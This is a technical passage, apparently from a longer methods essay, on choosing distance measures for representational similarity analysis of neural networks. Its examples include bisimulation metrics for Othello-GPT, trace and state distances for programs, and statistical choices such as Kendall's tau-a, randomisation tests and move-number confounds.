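Changing the reward changes the distances even if the moves stay the same. If the agent lost 1 for pushing against either end of the line, the neighbouring distances would be 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, and positions 1 and 2 would be further apart than 2 and 3 instead of closer together. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) computes the metric for a grid of 31 cells with two rooms and a hallway, where the agent gains 1 for entering a goal cell and loses 1 for moving towards a wall. The row of cells next to the hallway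 cell was the furthest from it, even though that row contains one of the nearest cells by path distance.

Othello's rules don't attach a reward to each move, so the researcher has to choose one. For a network that predicts legal moves, the obvious choice is to base the reward on legality. An illegal move scores 1 and leads to a dead end where nothing further scores, while a legal move scores 0. If two boards have different legal moves, the reward difference is 1 and the next states are 1 apart, so after discounting the next states' distance by γ, the total is 1 + γ. If the boards have the same legal moves, any difference appears later and is discounted further. The distance is therefore (1 + γ)γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the length of the shortest distinguishing sequence. This is a fixed multiple of the distance based on distinguishing sequences, so the two predictions are the same for correlation-based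 RSA.

Another choice is a reward of 1 for the move that completes a win for Black. This separates the full boards that legal moves alone don't distinguish, but discounting shrinks the distances between early boards. In full-length games with γ = 0.9, two boards after ten moves can be at most 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, apart, while two boards with one move left can be 1 apart. In a sample from all stages of the game, the predicted distances would mostly reflect how close each board was to the end. The researcher could avoid this by setting γ to 1, which is safe here because every game ends, or by comparing only boards with the same number of discs.

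The maximum over actions is also odd for a two-player game. It selects whichever continuation makes the two boards differ most, even if one player has to make a terrible move.

### Following a policy

Castro describes the metric as pessimistic for this reason, and gives an example in which two states have the same value although their distance can be as large as one likes. The best action in one state has the label a and the best action in the other has the label b, so the metric keeps comparing a good action with a bad one. Castro's alternative follows a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

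dᵖ(x, y) = |rᵖ(x) − rᵖ(y)| + γ W(Pᵖ(x), Pᵖ(y)).

The superscript p marks averages over the actions that π chooses. There is no maximum, and the actions no longer need the same labels. On the line with a reward at the right end, the policy "always move right" gives the same distances as before, while "always move left" makes every distance 0 because the agent never collects the reward.

Legality also cannot serve as the reward under a policy that chooses only legal moves, because illegal moves never occur and every distance is 0. The researcher needs another reward, such as the number of discs that each move flips or the final result. Random legal play is a suitable policy for the main version of Othello-GPT, and a model of strong play would suit the championship version.

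For large problems, Castro trained a small network to take the activations of agents that play Atari games and estimate the policy-based distance between states. In *Space Invaders*, the estimated distance from the opening frame peaked when the agent destroyed an alien, and the most distant frames typically showed the agent about to die. This illustrates what the metric responds to, but it is not an RSA test, because the distances came from a separately trained network and not from the spacing of the agent's activations.

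Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, simplified the calculation by removing the transport step. Their distance lets the two next states vary independently:

U(x, y) = |rᵖ(x) − rᵖ(y)| + γ × the average of U(x′, y′).

In the earlier example, x wins half the time and y three quarters of the time. Independent games from x and y have different results with probability 1/2, so U(x, y) is 0.45. Two independent games from x also have different results half the time, so U(x, x) is 0.45 as well. Under U, a state with an unpredictable future is therefore at a positive distance from itself.

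RSA leaves out the diagonal, but the same effect raises the other entries for unpredictable states. A corrected version subtracts half of U(x, x) and half of U(y, y) from U(x, y), which leaves 0.056 in the example. This is 0.9 times the square of the difference in winning probability, while the transport version gave 0.9 times the difference itself. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that states can always be represented as points whose squared Euclidean distances equal the corrected distances. It therefore makes sense to compare the corrected distances with squared activation distances.

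Matching the distances exactly may require as many dimensions as there are states, but an approximate match needs far fewer. The paper's bound guarantees that 512 dimensions, the width of Othello-GPT, are enough to represent a thousand states with every squared distance correct to within about a third.

### The cost of computing them

According to Castro and colleagues, the computation needed in practice grows as N⁵ times the number of actions for the original bisimulation metric and as N⁴ for MICo, where N is the number of states. For a thousand states, that is 10¹⁵ against 10¹², before the other factors. A deterministic world needs much less computation because each action has only one result. Each round takes one lookup for every pair of states and every action, so the computation per round grows as N².

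Othello is deterministic but has far too many states to list. A researcher with a sample of boards can instead compare each pair by looking only a few moves ahead. If about ten moves are legal at each step, looking four moves ahead takes up to 10,000 comparisons per pair, or about five billion for all 499,500 pairs of a thousand boards. If boards are labelled by their legal moves, most pairs need fewer comparisons because their labels differ from the start.

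MICo can also be estimated from randomly sampled pairs of observed moves. Each pair nudges the estimate for the two starting states towards the difference in their rewards plus the discounted estimate for the two states that followed. The original metric is harder to estimate this way because sampling usually biases the transport step.

### Matching moves under board symmetry

The four Othello openings are one position in different orientations, but every distance so far that compares actions by label treats some of them as different. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) points out that ordinary bisimulation metrics cannot represent symmetries of this kind. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden introduced lax bisimulation, which lets an action in one state correspond to a different action in the other.

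To compute the lax distance between states x and y, the researcher matches each action in x to the action in y with the most similar reward and next state, then matches each action in y to one in x in the same way. The distance is the largest difference found among these matches. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes this as a two-way matching that covers symmetries as a special case. The lax distance is never larger than the ordinary bisimulation distance and never smaller than the difference in value between the two states.

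On the line where pushing against either end gives a penalty of 1, positions 1 and 5 are 3.439 apart under the ordinary metric. Under the lax metric their distance is 0, because "left" at one end matches "right" at the other, and positions 2 and 4 are also at distance 0. When the only reward is at the right end, the line lacks this symmetry, and the lax distances equal the ordinary ones.

After d3, White can reply c3, e3 or c5. Reflecting the board turns these moves into c3, c5 and e3, which are White's replies to c4, and every later move has a reflected partner too. If the reward doesn't depend on the names of the squares, as with the number of discs flipped, all four openings are at distance 0 from each other.

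Lax matching can treat too many states as the same, because several actions in one state may have the same best match in the other. If legality were the only label, a board with three legal moves could be at distance 0 from a board with twelve. For Othello it is safer to compare one board with every rotation and reflection of the other and keep the smallest distance, as with the sets of legal moves. This works with any distance that stays the same when both boards are rotated or reflected in the same way, and the result still obeys the triangle inequality.

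The twelve boards after two moves can test this prediction. They form three groups of four equivalent boards, so 18 of their 66 pairs should be at distance 0 and the other 48 should not. The four openings alone cannot test it, because all six distances between them are 0. Representing equivalent boards the same way would be of little use to Othello-GPT, which must output specific squares, but of more use to a network that only estimates who is winning.

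### Distances from chosen tests

A researcher can compare states by the outcomes of a chosen set of tests instead of considering every possible future. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (Zhou, 2026) does this for agents that cannot see the whole state of their world. Each test has a fixed rule for choosing the next actions and an outcome to record. It can also include a change to the simulated world, such as moving the agent to a corner.

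An agent's history may be consistent with several hidden states. The simulator therefore draws a hidden state according to its probability given the history, runs the test, and repeats this to estimate the probabilities of the outcomes. The distance between histories h and h′ is a weighted average over the tests,

d(h, h′) = Σ w(τ) Δ(P(τ, h), P(τ, h′)),

where τ is a test, w(τ) is its weight, P(τ, h) gives the outcome probabilities, and Δ is a distance between two sets of probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For outcomes in categories, Zhou uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The result is a pseudometric because two histories with identical outcomes on every test are at distance 0.

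Suppose a goal is hidden in one of three corners and a test reveals which. The distance is 2/3 between an agent that knows the corner and one that considers all three equally likely. It is 1 between the first agent and one that knows the goal is in a different corner.

In Othello the list of moves determines the board, so there is no hidden state to sample. Whether symmetric boards have a distance of 0 depends only on which outcome is recorded. If we play two random legal moves and record them, the boards after d3 and c4 differ only in the replies to c3, and the distance between them is 1/6. If we instead play at random to the end and record only the winner, the four openings have identical outcome probabilities by symmetry, so all the distances between them are 0.

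Zhou used 100 equally weighted tests in each of six simulated environments to measure the distances between histories, and asked whether a network's latent states for those histories should be the same distances apart. One network received an extra penalty whenever its latent distances differed from the test distances. Another was trained to predict the test distances with a separate decoder, a small network that took two latent states as input, so the latent states themselves did not have to be those distances apart.

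To score the spacing, Zhou multiplies all the latent distances z by the constant c that brings them closest to the test distances t, and computes

distortion = √( Σ(cz − t)² / Σt² ).

A perfect match scores 0, and a network that puts every history at the same point scores 1. (Zhou also proves that the score depends on the coordinates of the latent space, so a low value does not by itself make a network better.)

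In a grid world with a hidden goal, the decoder's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true test distances on 2,000 new pairs. The same network's latent distances had a distortion of 0.41, compared with 0.19 for a network trained to match the test distances directly and 0.17 for the best arrangement of points that a standard scaling algorithm found. Some of the difference between the networks is expected, because only one was trained on its latent spacing. But the decoder here recovered the distances between states accurately from a network whose activations match them rather poorly, so RSA on the activations would miss much of what the decoder finds.

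The two networks also planned differently. The table gives the share of grid-world episodes in which each network's planning succeeded, for goals from the training set and for a goal in a corner that had none during training.

| Extra training signal | Familiar goals | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the outcomes of the tests | 81.4% | 57.4% |
| Predict test distances with a decoder | 79.2% | 51.4% |
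| Predict beliefs about the hidden state | 84.2% | 74.0% |
| Match latent distances to test distances | 87.4% | 79.8% |

With hidden features outside the training set, matching the distances directly beat the decoder by 26.1 percentage points and belief prediction by 6.4 across all six environments. The decoder added about 263,000 parameters and changed the route of the training signal, so the comparison doesn't prove that Euclidean spacing caused the improvement.

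Zhou also trained a network only to predict observations and rewards. Its short-term predictions were good, but it did not preserve information that the agent would need later. As it predicted up to 20 steps ahead after receiving a clue to the goal, its observation error stayed below 0.01, while the accuracy of a linear probe for the goal fell from 95% to 42% and the distortion rose from 0.12 to 0.61.

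The choice of tests made a large difference. When Zhou removed the test that reveals the goal, success with the new goal fell from 79.8% to 41.2%, nearly as low as the 39.2% from assigning the target distances to random pairs. The tests also required roughly 500 million simulator steps for each environment. Anyone applying the method to a game has to decide in advance which differences matter, and a predicted matrix from the wrong tests could miss those differences even if the network represents them well.

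## Comparing program states and execution traces

The state of a running program consists of the values of its variables, the contents of its memory and its position in the code. This state, the code and any input still to arrive together determine what the program does next. Researchers may compare programs by their current states, by the execution traces that led to those states, or by their future behaviour.

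| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | x = 1 | y = 2 | x = 1 |
| Line 2 | y = 2 | x = 1 | y = 2 |
| Line 3 | z = x + y | z = x + y | z = x × y |

After line 2, all three programs have x = 1, y = 2 and no value for z. But program 2 reached this state by a different route, and program 3 is about to compute a different z. In the next table, the variable columns count the variables that differ. A trace lists the state after each line, and the trace columns count the edits that turn one trace into the other.

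| Pair | Variables after line 2 | Trace up to line 2 | Value of z still to come | Final variables | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | same | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | different | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | different | 1 | 2 |

Programs 2 and 3 are equally far from program 1 when we compare whole traces, but only program 2 is identical to program 1 when we compare final variables.

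Programs 1 and 3 are identical through the end of line 2, so a transformer that reads code from left to right has the same activations for both at that point, whatever it has learned. To test whether the network represents what each program does next, the researcher has to record activations later or show the network the whole program before asking about a point in the middle.

### A distance for each

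For two states σ and τ with the same variables, a weighted version of Hamming distance is

d(σ, τ) = Σᵥ wᵥ cᵥ(σ(v), τ(v)),

where wᵥ is the weight of variable v and cᵥ is a cost that suits its type. True and false can cost 1. For whole numbers a and b, the cost could be the smaller of |a − b| and 10, divided by 10. A counter that goes from 3 to 4 then adds 0.1, and one that goes from 3 to 4,000 adds 1. The final states of programs 1 and 3 are 0.1 apart under this cost. The position in the code can be one more variable, and the researcher has to choose its weight, much as with castling rights in chess.

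*Explaining Abstract Counterexamples* (Chaki, Groce and Strichman, 2004) describes states by relations such as x < y instead of by exact numbers. Comparing states by which relations hold would suit a network that tracks which branch the program will take but not every value.

For two traces s and t, edit distance works as it does for text, with whole states in place of characters. If E(i, j) is the distance between the first i states of s and the first j states of t, then

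E(i, j) = min[ E(i − 1, j) + 1, E(i, j − 1) + 1, E(i − 1, j − 1) + c(sᵢ, tⱼ) ].

The cost c is 0 for equal states and 1 otherwise, and E(i, 0) = i and E(0, j) = j. Filling in this table takes one step for each pair of states, so comparing every pair among a thousand traces of a thousand states each takes about 500 billion steps. The distance is never smaller than the difference between the two traces' lengths. In a sample of short and long runs, it would mostly reflect differences in run length, just as Hamming distance partly reflects the move number in Othello.

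To compare behaviour, the researcher runs both programs on a set of test inputs and calculates the share of inputs for which the outputs differ. Suppose x and y are inputs from 0 to 9 instead of fixed numbers. Programs 1 and 2 agree on all 100 pairs of inputs, and program 3 differs from them on 98, all except (0, 0) and (2, 2). A test set with only those two pairs would give a distance of 0 between all three programs.

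### Lining up runs of different length

Most work on trace distances comes from software engineers who want to repair programs or find bugs. *Qlose*, by D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh, uses trace distances to choose between repairs to students' programs. In the paper's example, a student's loop searches a string for a character but stops one position too early. One repair lets the loop run one step further. Another replaces the comparison inside the loop with a condition that happens to give the right answers on the tests. Each repair changes one expression, so counting code changes doesn't distinguish them.

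D'Antoni and colleagues compare the runs of the original and repaired programs on tests that the original passed. They pair the steps in order, count the pairs that differ, and add the difference in length. On one test the student's program takes ten steps, counting the start and the exit. The sensible repair takes the same ten steps, so its distance is 0. The other repair returns during its first pass through the loop and takes four steps. Its distance is 8 if steps are compared by line number, 7 if by the values of the variables, and 8 if by both.

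Pairing steps by number works badly once one run gets ahead of the other. For the line numbers in this example, pairing gives a distance of 8, while edit distance is 6 because deleting three passes through the loop makes the two lists identical.

Time warping is more lenient because it lets one step match several consecutive steps of the other trace. The distance is the sum of the differences between matched steps. Suppose one program sets x to 1 and then adds 2 to it three times in a loop, and another does the additions on three separate lines. If the trace includes a step each time the loop checks whether to continue, x takes the values 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 in the first program and 1, 3, 5, 7 in the second. The edit distance between these traces is 4, and the time-warped distance is 0.

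Dynamic time warping distances can violate the triangle inequality. The trace "0" is at distance 1 from "0, 1", and "0, 1" is at distance 1 from "1, 1, 1", but "0" is at distance 3 from "1, 1, 1". RSA can still use a matrix of these distances because it doesn't require the triangle inequality.

Groce, Chaki and colleagues, in *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, compare runs without aligning them. They set a maximum number of passes for each loop, write the loop out that many times, and give every assignment in the resulting program its own name. Each run's history is then a list of values for the same names, and the distance between two runs is the Hamming distance between their lists, which is the number of names whose values differ. Given a failing run, their tool searches for the most similar successful run, so that the differences help explain the error.

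The method computes a value for every assignment, whether or not the run reaches it, so the distance between two runs can include differences in lines that neither run executes. One example program is meant to find the smallest and largest of three numbers. It fails on the inputs 1, 0, 1, and the closest successful run has the inputs 1, 1, 1. The two runs differ in five values, one of which belongs to a line that neither run executes.

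Chaki and colleagues built an alignment-based distance to avoid this. Two steps can match only if they are at the same place in the code, each step can match at most one other, and matched steps must appear in the same order in both traces. The distance is the smallest total penalty over all such alignments, where an unmatched step adds a larger penalty than any difference between two matched steps.

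The alignment distance is closer to how a person would compare two runs, but it did not always give better explanations. In the code of a small operating system, the closest successful run under this distance added irrelevant steps that postponed the error. The resulting explanation was useless for finding the bug, whereas the older distance gave the best possible explanation.

Comparing runs without regard to the order of their steps takes much less computation. A program spectrum summarizes a run using information such as the set of code blocks it executed or the number of times it executed each one. Renieris and Reiss (2003), in *Fault Localization With Nearest Neighbor Queries*, use the Hamming distance between sets of executed blocks as one way to find the successful run most like a failing one. They point out that counts cause trouble with loops, since a run that goes through a loop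 10 times may be very similar to one that goes through it 10,000 times.

If we list the statements that each program executes, programs 1 and 2 are at distance 0 and programs 1 and 3 are at distance 2. This list, called a spectrum, is a useful control in RSA. If it predicts the activations as well as the full trace does, there is no evidence that the network represents the order of the steps.

### Renamed variables, pointers and endless runs

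Variable-wise distances assume that we know which variables correspond. *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2016) groups students' correct solutions even when their variable names differ. Two programs match if they have the same loop structure and their variables can be paired one to one so that paired variables take the same values in the same order on a fixed set of inputs. For example, two students' programs for computing the derivative of a polynomial store the answer in "result" and "deriv" respectively, but both variables hold the same lists of numbers in the same order.

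This gives only a yes or no answer. To get a distance, a researcher can line up the steps, count how often each variable in one program differs in value from each variable in the other, and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing of variables with the fewest total differences. It also makes sense to compute the distance without renaming. A network that continues a program has to write the right names, so its activations probably depend on them.

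Pointers are harder to compare because a pointer holds a memory address, and the same program may put the same list at different addresses in two runs. Comparing raw addresses would count a difference that has no effect on an ordinary program. But comparing only the contents can miss whether two names share an object, so the state has to include that as well. In Python, `a = [1]` followed by `b = a` gives two names for one list, while `a = [1]` followed by `b = [1]` gives two lists. Printing `a` and `b` gives the same values in both programs, but if the next line appends 2 to `a`, `b` becomes `[1, 2]` in the first program and stays `[1]` in the second.

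Some programs never stop, and no method can decide in general which ones. D'Antoni and colleagues set the distance between two runs to infinity if either fails to terminate, but a correlation cannot be computed with an infinite entry. A researcher can instead stop every run after the same number of steps and treat "still running" as a possible outcome.

### The Karel experiments

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a network represents the states between a program's input and its output. They used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their version has an eight-by-eight grid and five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It has no loops or branches, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

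Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next symbol in examples built from them. Each example contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. The examples did not include the intermediate grids. By the end of training, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

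While the network wrote each program, the researchers executed the instructions it had written so far. They recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They averaged the network's activations over its layers, which gave 1,024 numbers per instruction. They then trained probes to predict the three features from these numbers. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

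A probe might also score well if the activations contain only a list of the instructions so far and the probe itself learns to work out where the robot is. If so, a probe should be able to learn different meanings for the same instructions equally well. Jin and Rinard therefore executed the same programs again with altered meanings and trained new probes on the original activations. One version swapped left and right turns, and the other reassigned all five instructions, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward.

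| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings did best with every probe, which is evidence that the activations contain more than a list of instructions. Swapping left and right is probably the fairer control, although its effect is small. The swap mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a probe can easily convert the original state into the altered one. Reassigning all the meanings makes the task harder, because the two marker instructions normally leave all three features unchanged, but under the new meanings every instruction turns or moves the robot. This may account for part of the larger drop. The two-layer probe reached 76.1% on meanings the network had never learned, so a high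 score from a powerful probe is weak evidence without such a control.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) checks its linear probes of program properties by retraining them on randomly shuffled labels. Jin and Rinard argue that random labels can't test the instruction-list explanation, because they destroy the programs' structure along with their meaning.

The probes also predicted the states that would follow instructions the network had not yet written. Two instructions ahead, the two-layer probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumed the current state would not change. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than the baseline (79.2% against 83.9%). The baseline had the advantage of using the true current state, so the result is some evidence that the activations contain information about the network's future behaviour.

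Jin and Rinard did not measure distances between activations. An RSA version of their study could use pairs of programs such as "left, left" and "right, right". Both programs leave the robot facing backwards, so the distance between their final states is 0. The distance between their traces of states is 1, because the robot faces a different way after the first turn, and the distance between their lists of instructions is 2. The researcher would need to give the network the same starting and final grids for both programs, because it reads the grids before it writes the program and its activations surely depend on them.

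### An early use of RSA on code

Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, applied RSA to CodeBERT, a transformer that turns code into vectors. They used 255 programming problems with correct and incorrect solutions in six languages. They built their comparison matrix by converting each problem's written description into a vector with the language model BERT, not by running the programs.

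The rank correlation between the two matrices was low at every layer of the original CodeBERT. It rose after the researchers fine-tuned the network to match descriptions with code, mostly in the deeper layers, and peaked one layer before the last. This is expected because the fine-tuning directly rewards the network for relating code to descriptions. The correlation was also higher, by as much as 500% in languages such as Java, when CodeBERT received the description along with the code, but in that case both matrices came partly from the same text.

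When CodeBERT received only code, correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning raised both scores by about the same amount, and Naik and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned surface patterns instead of meaning. Their matrix could not have separated a correct solution from one with a single wrong line, since both have the same description, but a matrix of differences between the programs' outputs on test inputs could have done so.

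### How language models follow a program

More recently, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to give the value of a variable named on the last line of a program. Before that line come 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q. Finding the answer can take up to four steps, and other assignments are distractions. Early in training, the network guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56%, largely by picking the number on the first or second line. Eventually it was right on more than 99.9% of new programs.

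To find where the network stored the value, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, copied activations from the changed run into the original run, and checked whether the answer changed. In most programs, the value moved from one assignment to the next and then to the end of the last line. When the answer was on the first line, the value often moved directly to the end of the last line at an early layer, apparently because the network still used the shortcut it had learned earlier.

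For these programs, variable-wise Hamming distance over all the variables would probably predict the activations at the last position poorly, because the network needs only one value there. A distance that is 0 when the requested values match and 1 otherwise should do better. Testing for the whole state would require combining activations from many positions in the program. Trace distance predicts that two programs with the same answer will still produce different activations if one needs two steps and the other four. This difference seems more likely in the middle layers than at the output.

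In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared loops with unrolled versions of the same computation, mainly in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small open model. The two short Python programs in each pair had the same inputs and the same one-digit answer. The final-output distance between them is therefore 0, and so is the time-warping distance if it compares only the values that both programs compute. They are further apart when measured by edit distance or by the list of lines visited.

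At each layer, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the correct answer. They also copied the activations into a prompt with the question but not the code, and checked whether the remaining layers could produce the answer. Across six types of task, when both tests succeeded, the probe did so an average of 10.7 layers earlier.

The probe could decode the answer at about the same depth for loops and unrolled programs, but the network converted it into a usable form more often when the program was a loop. In 107 pairs of programs that update two variables, the two forms stayed closely aligned until layer 21, after which the network favoured the correct answer more strongly for the loop version. Copying part of the computation at layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers.

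A prediction of distance 0 between the two forms may therefore fit the middle layers better than the late ones, though Chen and colleagues did not measure distances between activations. When the network gives a wrong answer, the true trace describes a computation that the network did not reproduce, so researchers should score programs with right and wrong answers separately.

A network may also get the right output without following the trace. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 255 implementations of 60 problems. When GPT-5, a 2025 model, had to answer directly, it correctly predicted every output for every implementation in 84.6% of the problems. It correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about values partway through the run. Its score on those questions rose to 64.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

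If GPT-5 skips the intermediate states, final-output distance should predict its activations better than trace distance. However, the two percentages are not quite comparable, because the questions about intermediate values concentrate on difficult parts of the code, such as nested loops. A model may also represent a value that it fails to report. When the model reasons in writing, it puts some of the trace into its own text, so trace distance should fit the activations better in that case.

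*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that language models reconstruct a program's state from familiar patterns in code, without simulating execution at all. Gao and colleagues found that models usually did best on code written by models from the same family, which fits this view. If the view is right, programs with more similar text should have closer activations. Program 1 differs from program 3 in one symbol and from program 2 in four, so program 3 should be closer to program 1. If activation distances instead follow the final state, program 2 should be closer.

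## Scoring a predicted matrix against activations

After computing a predicted matrix, a researcher still has to choose how to measure distances between activations, how to correlate the two matrices, and what to compare the score with. These choices can change which hypothesis the results favor, even with the same network and states.

### Distances between activations

In the invented example, the activations for the four Othello openings form a rectangle, with corners at (0, 0) after d3, (0, 3) after c4, (4, 0) after f5 and (4, 3) after e6. With Euclidean distance, grouping the boards by flipped disc scored 0.87 and grouping them by closing disc scored 0.

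Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths but depends on where zero is. The vector for d3 has zero length, so it has no angle. Adding the same constant to every board's activations changes the angles but not the Euclidean distances, so it makes sense to subtract the average board's activations first. After this subtraction, the rectangle's distances of 3, 4 and 5 become cosine distances of 0.72, 1.28 and 2. The popular measure of 1 minus correlation instead subtracts each board's own average over the units, which does not remove a pattern that all the boards share.

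Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It turns the rectangle into a square, and both hypotheses then score 0.5.

Neuroscientists usually whiten activity patterns by the measurement noise, so that distances reflect how reliably a decoder could tell two patterns apart. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* claims that the distance matrix captures what any linear decoder could read, provided the patterns are whitened this way. A trained network normally has no measurement noise, so for Othello a reasonable substitute is the variation in activations across move orders that lead to the same board.

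Whitening activations by their covariance across the sampled boards requires a large sample. With 513 boards or fewer, whitening Othello-GPT's 512-dimensional activations this way generally puts every pair of boards at exactly the same distance, so the distances cannot be correlated with the predicted matrix. Estimating the covariance from a much larger set of boards avoids this.

### Correlations and ties

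Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of distances. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on the ranks of the distances, where tied distances share an average rank. Kendall's tau checks whether both matrices put each pair of entries in the same order. Its simplest version, tau-a, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. Another version, tau-b, divides by a smaller number if there are ties.

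| Prediction for the four openings | Pearson | Spearman | Tau-b | Tau-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Transport distance | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Hamming distance never puts two of these activation distances in the wrong order, but it predicts a tie between the distances of 4 and 5. Tau-a gives no credit for ties, while tau-b adjusts for them and so falls less.

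A rank correlation that penalises ties only lightly can score a vague hypothesis above a detailed one. Suppose six activation distances have the ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5. A detailed hypothesis predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and a vague one predicts only that the first three are smaller than the last three. The vague hypothesis scores higher on tau-b (0.77 against 0.73) but lower on tau-a (0.60 against 0.73). Nili and colleagues therefore recommend tau-a whenever any hypothesis predicts ties, although it takes much longer to compute than Spearman correlation. A faster alternative is the average Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties.

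Most of the distances between game states produce many tied entries, which lower the maximum tau-a a predicted matrix can reach. Hamming distances are small whole numbers, and the distance based on distinguishing sequences is 1 for most pairs of mid-game boards. If 99% of the entries are 1 and the rest share one smaller value, tau-a cannot exceed about 0.02. Tau-a scores are therefore useful for comparing hypotheses, but how far a score falls below 1 means little.

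### Several predictions at once

A network may represent several properties of a state, so a researcher can fit a weighted sum of predicted matrices to the activation matrix. Squared Euclidean distances suit this method because contributions from perpendicular directions add up. In the rectangle, the squared distance between two states is 16 if only their flipped discs differ, 9 if only their closing discs differ, and 25 if both differ. A regression on the two matrices therefore fits perfectly, although the closing-disc matrix scored 0 by itself.

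The regression weights should not be negative, because representing an additional property in its own direction cannot bring two boards closer together. The weights become unreliable when the predicted matrices resemble each other, as Hamming and Jaccard distance do for the openings. In that case it is better to measure how much each matrix improves the prediction for new boards when added to a regression that already includes the others.

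### Resampling boards instead of pairs

A thousand boards give 499,500 pairs, but each board appears in 999 of them. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* points out that this overlap violates the independence that standard tests assume.

A randomisation test deals with this by shuffling the board labels in one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputing the correlation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real order. The four openings have 24 possible orders, and 8 of them give the flipped-disc hypothesis the same score of 0.87, because swapping boards within a group or swapping the two groups leaves the predicted matrix unchanged. The p-value is 8/24, or 1/3. An ordinary test that treated the six pairs as independent would give about 0.03.

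To compare two hypotheses with a bootstrap, the researcher draws boards at random with replacement, scores both hypotheses on the pairs among them, and repeats this to see how much the difference in scores varies. Pairs that match a board with a copy of itself have to be left out. Boards from the same game share many discs, so it is safer to draw whole games. Neither method shows whether the result would hold for another network trained in the same way. Checking that requires training several networks.

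### Ceilings and untrained networks

Several copies can also be used to estimate how high a score could be, which is called the noise ceiling in brain research. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* estimates its lower bound by correlating each participant's matrix with the average matrix of the other participants, then averaging the results. With networks, the copies take the place of participants. If their matrices correlate with each other at only 0.6, then 0.55 is a good score for a prediction.

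The same boards should also go through a network with random weights. Random weights preserve much of the similarity between inputs, so lists that share many moves tend to have similar activations before any training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that a linear decoder could read a simple input feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. For RSA, the evidence of learning is the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores.

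### Move number as a confound

A network that represented only the move number could still match a matrix of Hamming distances well, because boards from different stages of a game differ on many squares. This confound is hard to avoid in transformers like Othello-GPT because they add a vector for each position in the sequence, so their activations encode the move number even before training.

A crude model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a board after p moves has p discs on random squares among the 60 that start empty, and each disc is equally likely to be black or white. Two boards after p and q moves share pq/60 occupied squares on average, and half of those hold discs of different colours. The average Hamming distance is therefore

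p + q − pq/40.

| Moves played on the two boards | Average Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 17.5 |
| 30 and 30 | 37.5 |
| 50 and 50 | 37.5 |
| 20 and 40 | 40 |
| 10 and 50 | 47.5 |

If the boards come evenly from all stages of the game, the difference in ply correlates at 0.63 with Hamming distance in this model. A network that spaced boards only by ply would get that score without representing any discs. Boards from actual games are less random, so their correlation would be different.

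The simplest remedy is to compare only boards at the same ply, compute a correlation for each ply, and average the results. Pooling the pairs from all plies would bring the problem back, because two boards after 10 moves differ much less than two boards after 30. Comparing boards at the same ply also rules out one-way path distance, which is infinite for all such pairs.

Another remedy is to partial out ply by removing its effect from both matrices before correlating them. In the crude model, the difference in ply accounts for 40% of the variance in Hamming distance, but the two plies together account for 93%, so a partial correlation that uses only the difference would leave most of the confound. Subtracting the average distance for each combination of plies, such as 20 and 40, from every entry with that combination works better. With 60 plies there are 1,830 combinations, so this requires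 a large sample or broader groups of plies. A randomisation test can also shuffle boards only within the same ply.

The most informative remedy is to choose pairs on which the hypotheses disagree, such as pairs of boards at the same ply that differ in the same number of squares but vary in how much their legal moves overlap. The last move should also match within each pair, because it is the input where the researcher records the activations.

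### Confounds that nobody has listed

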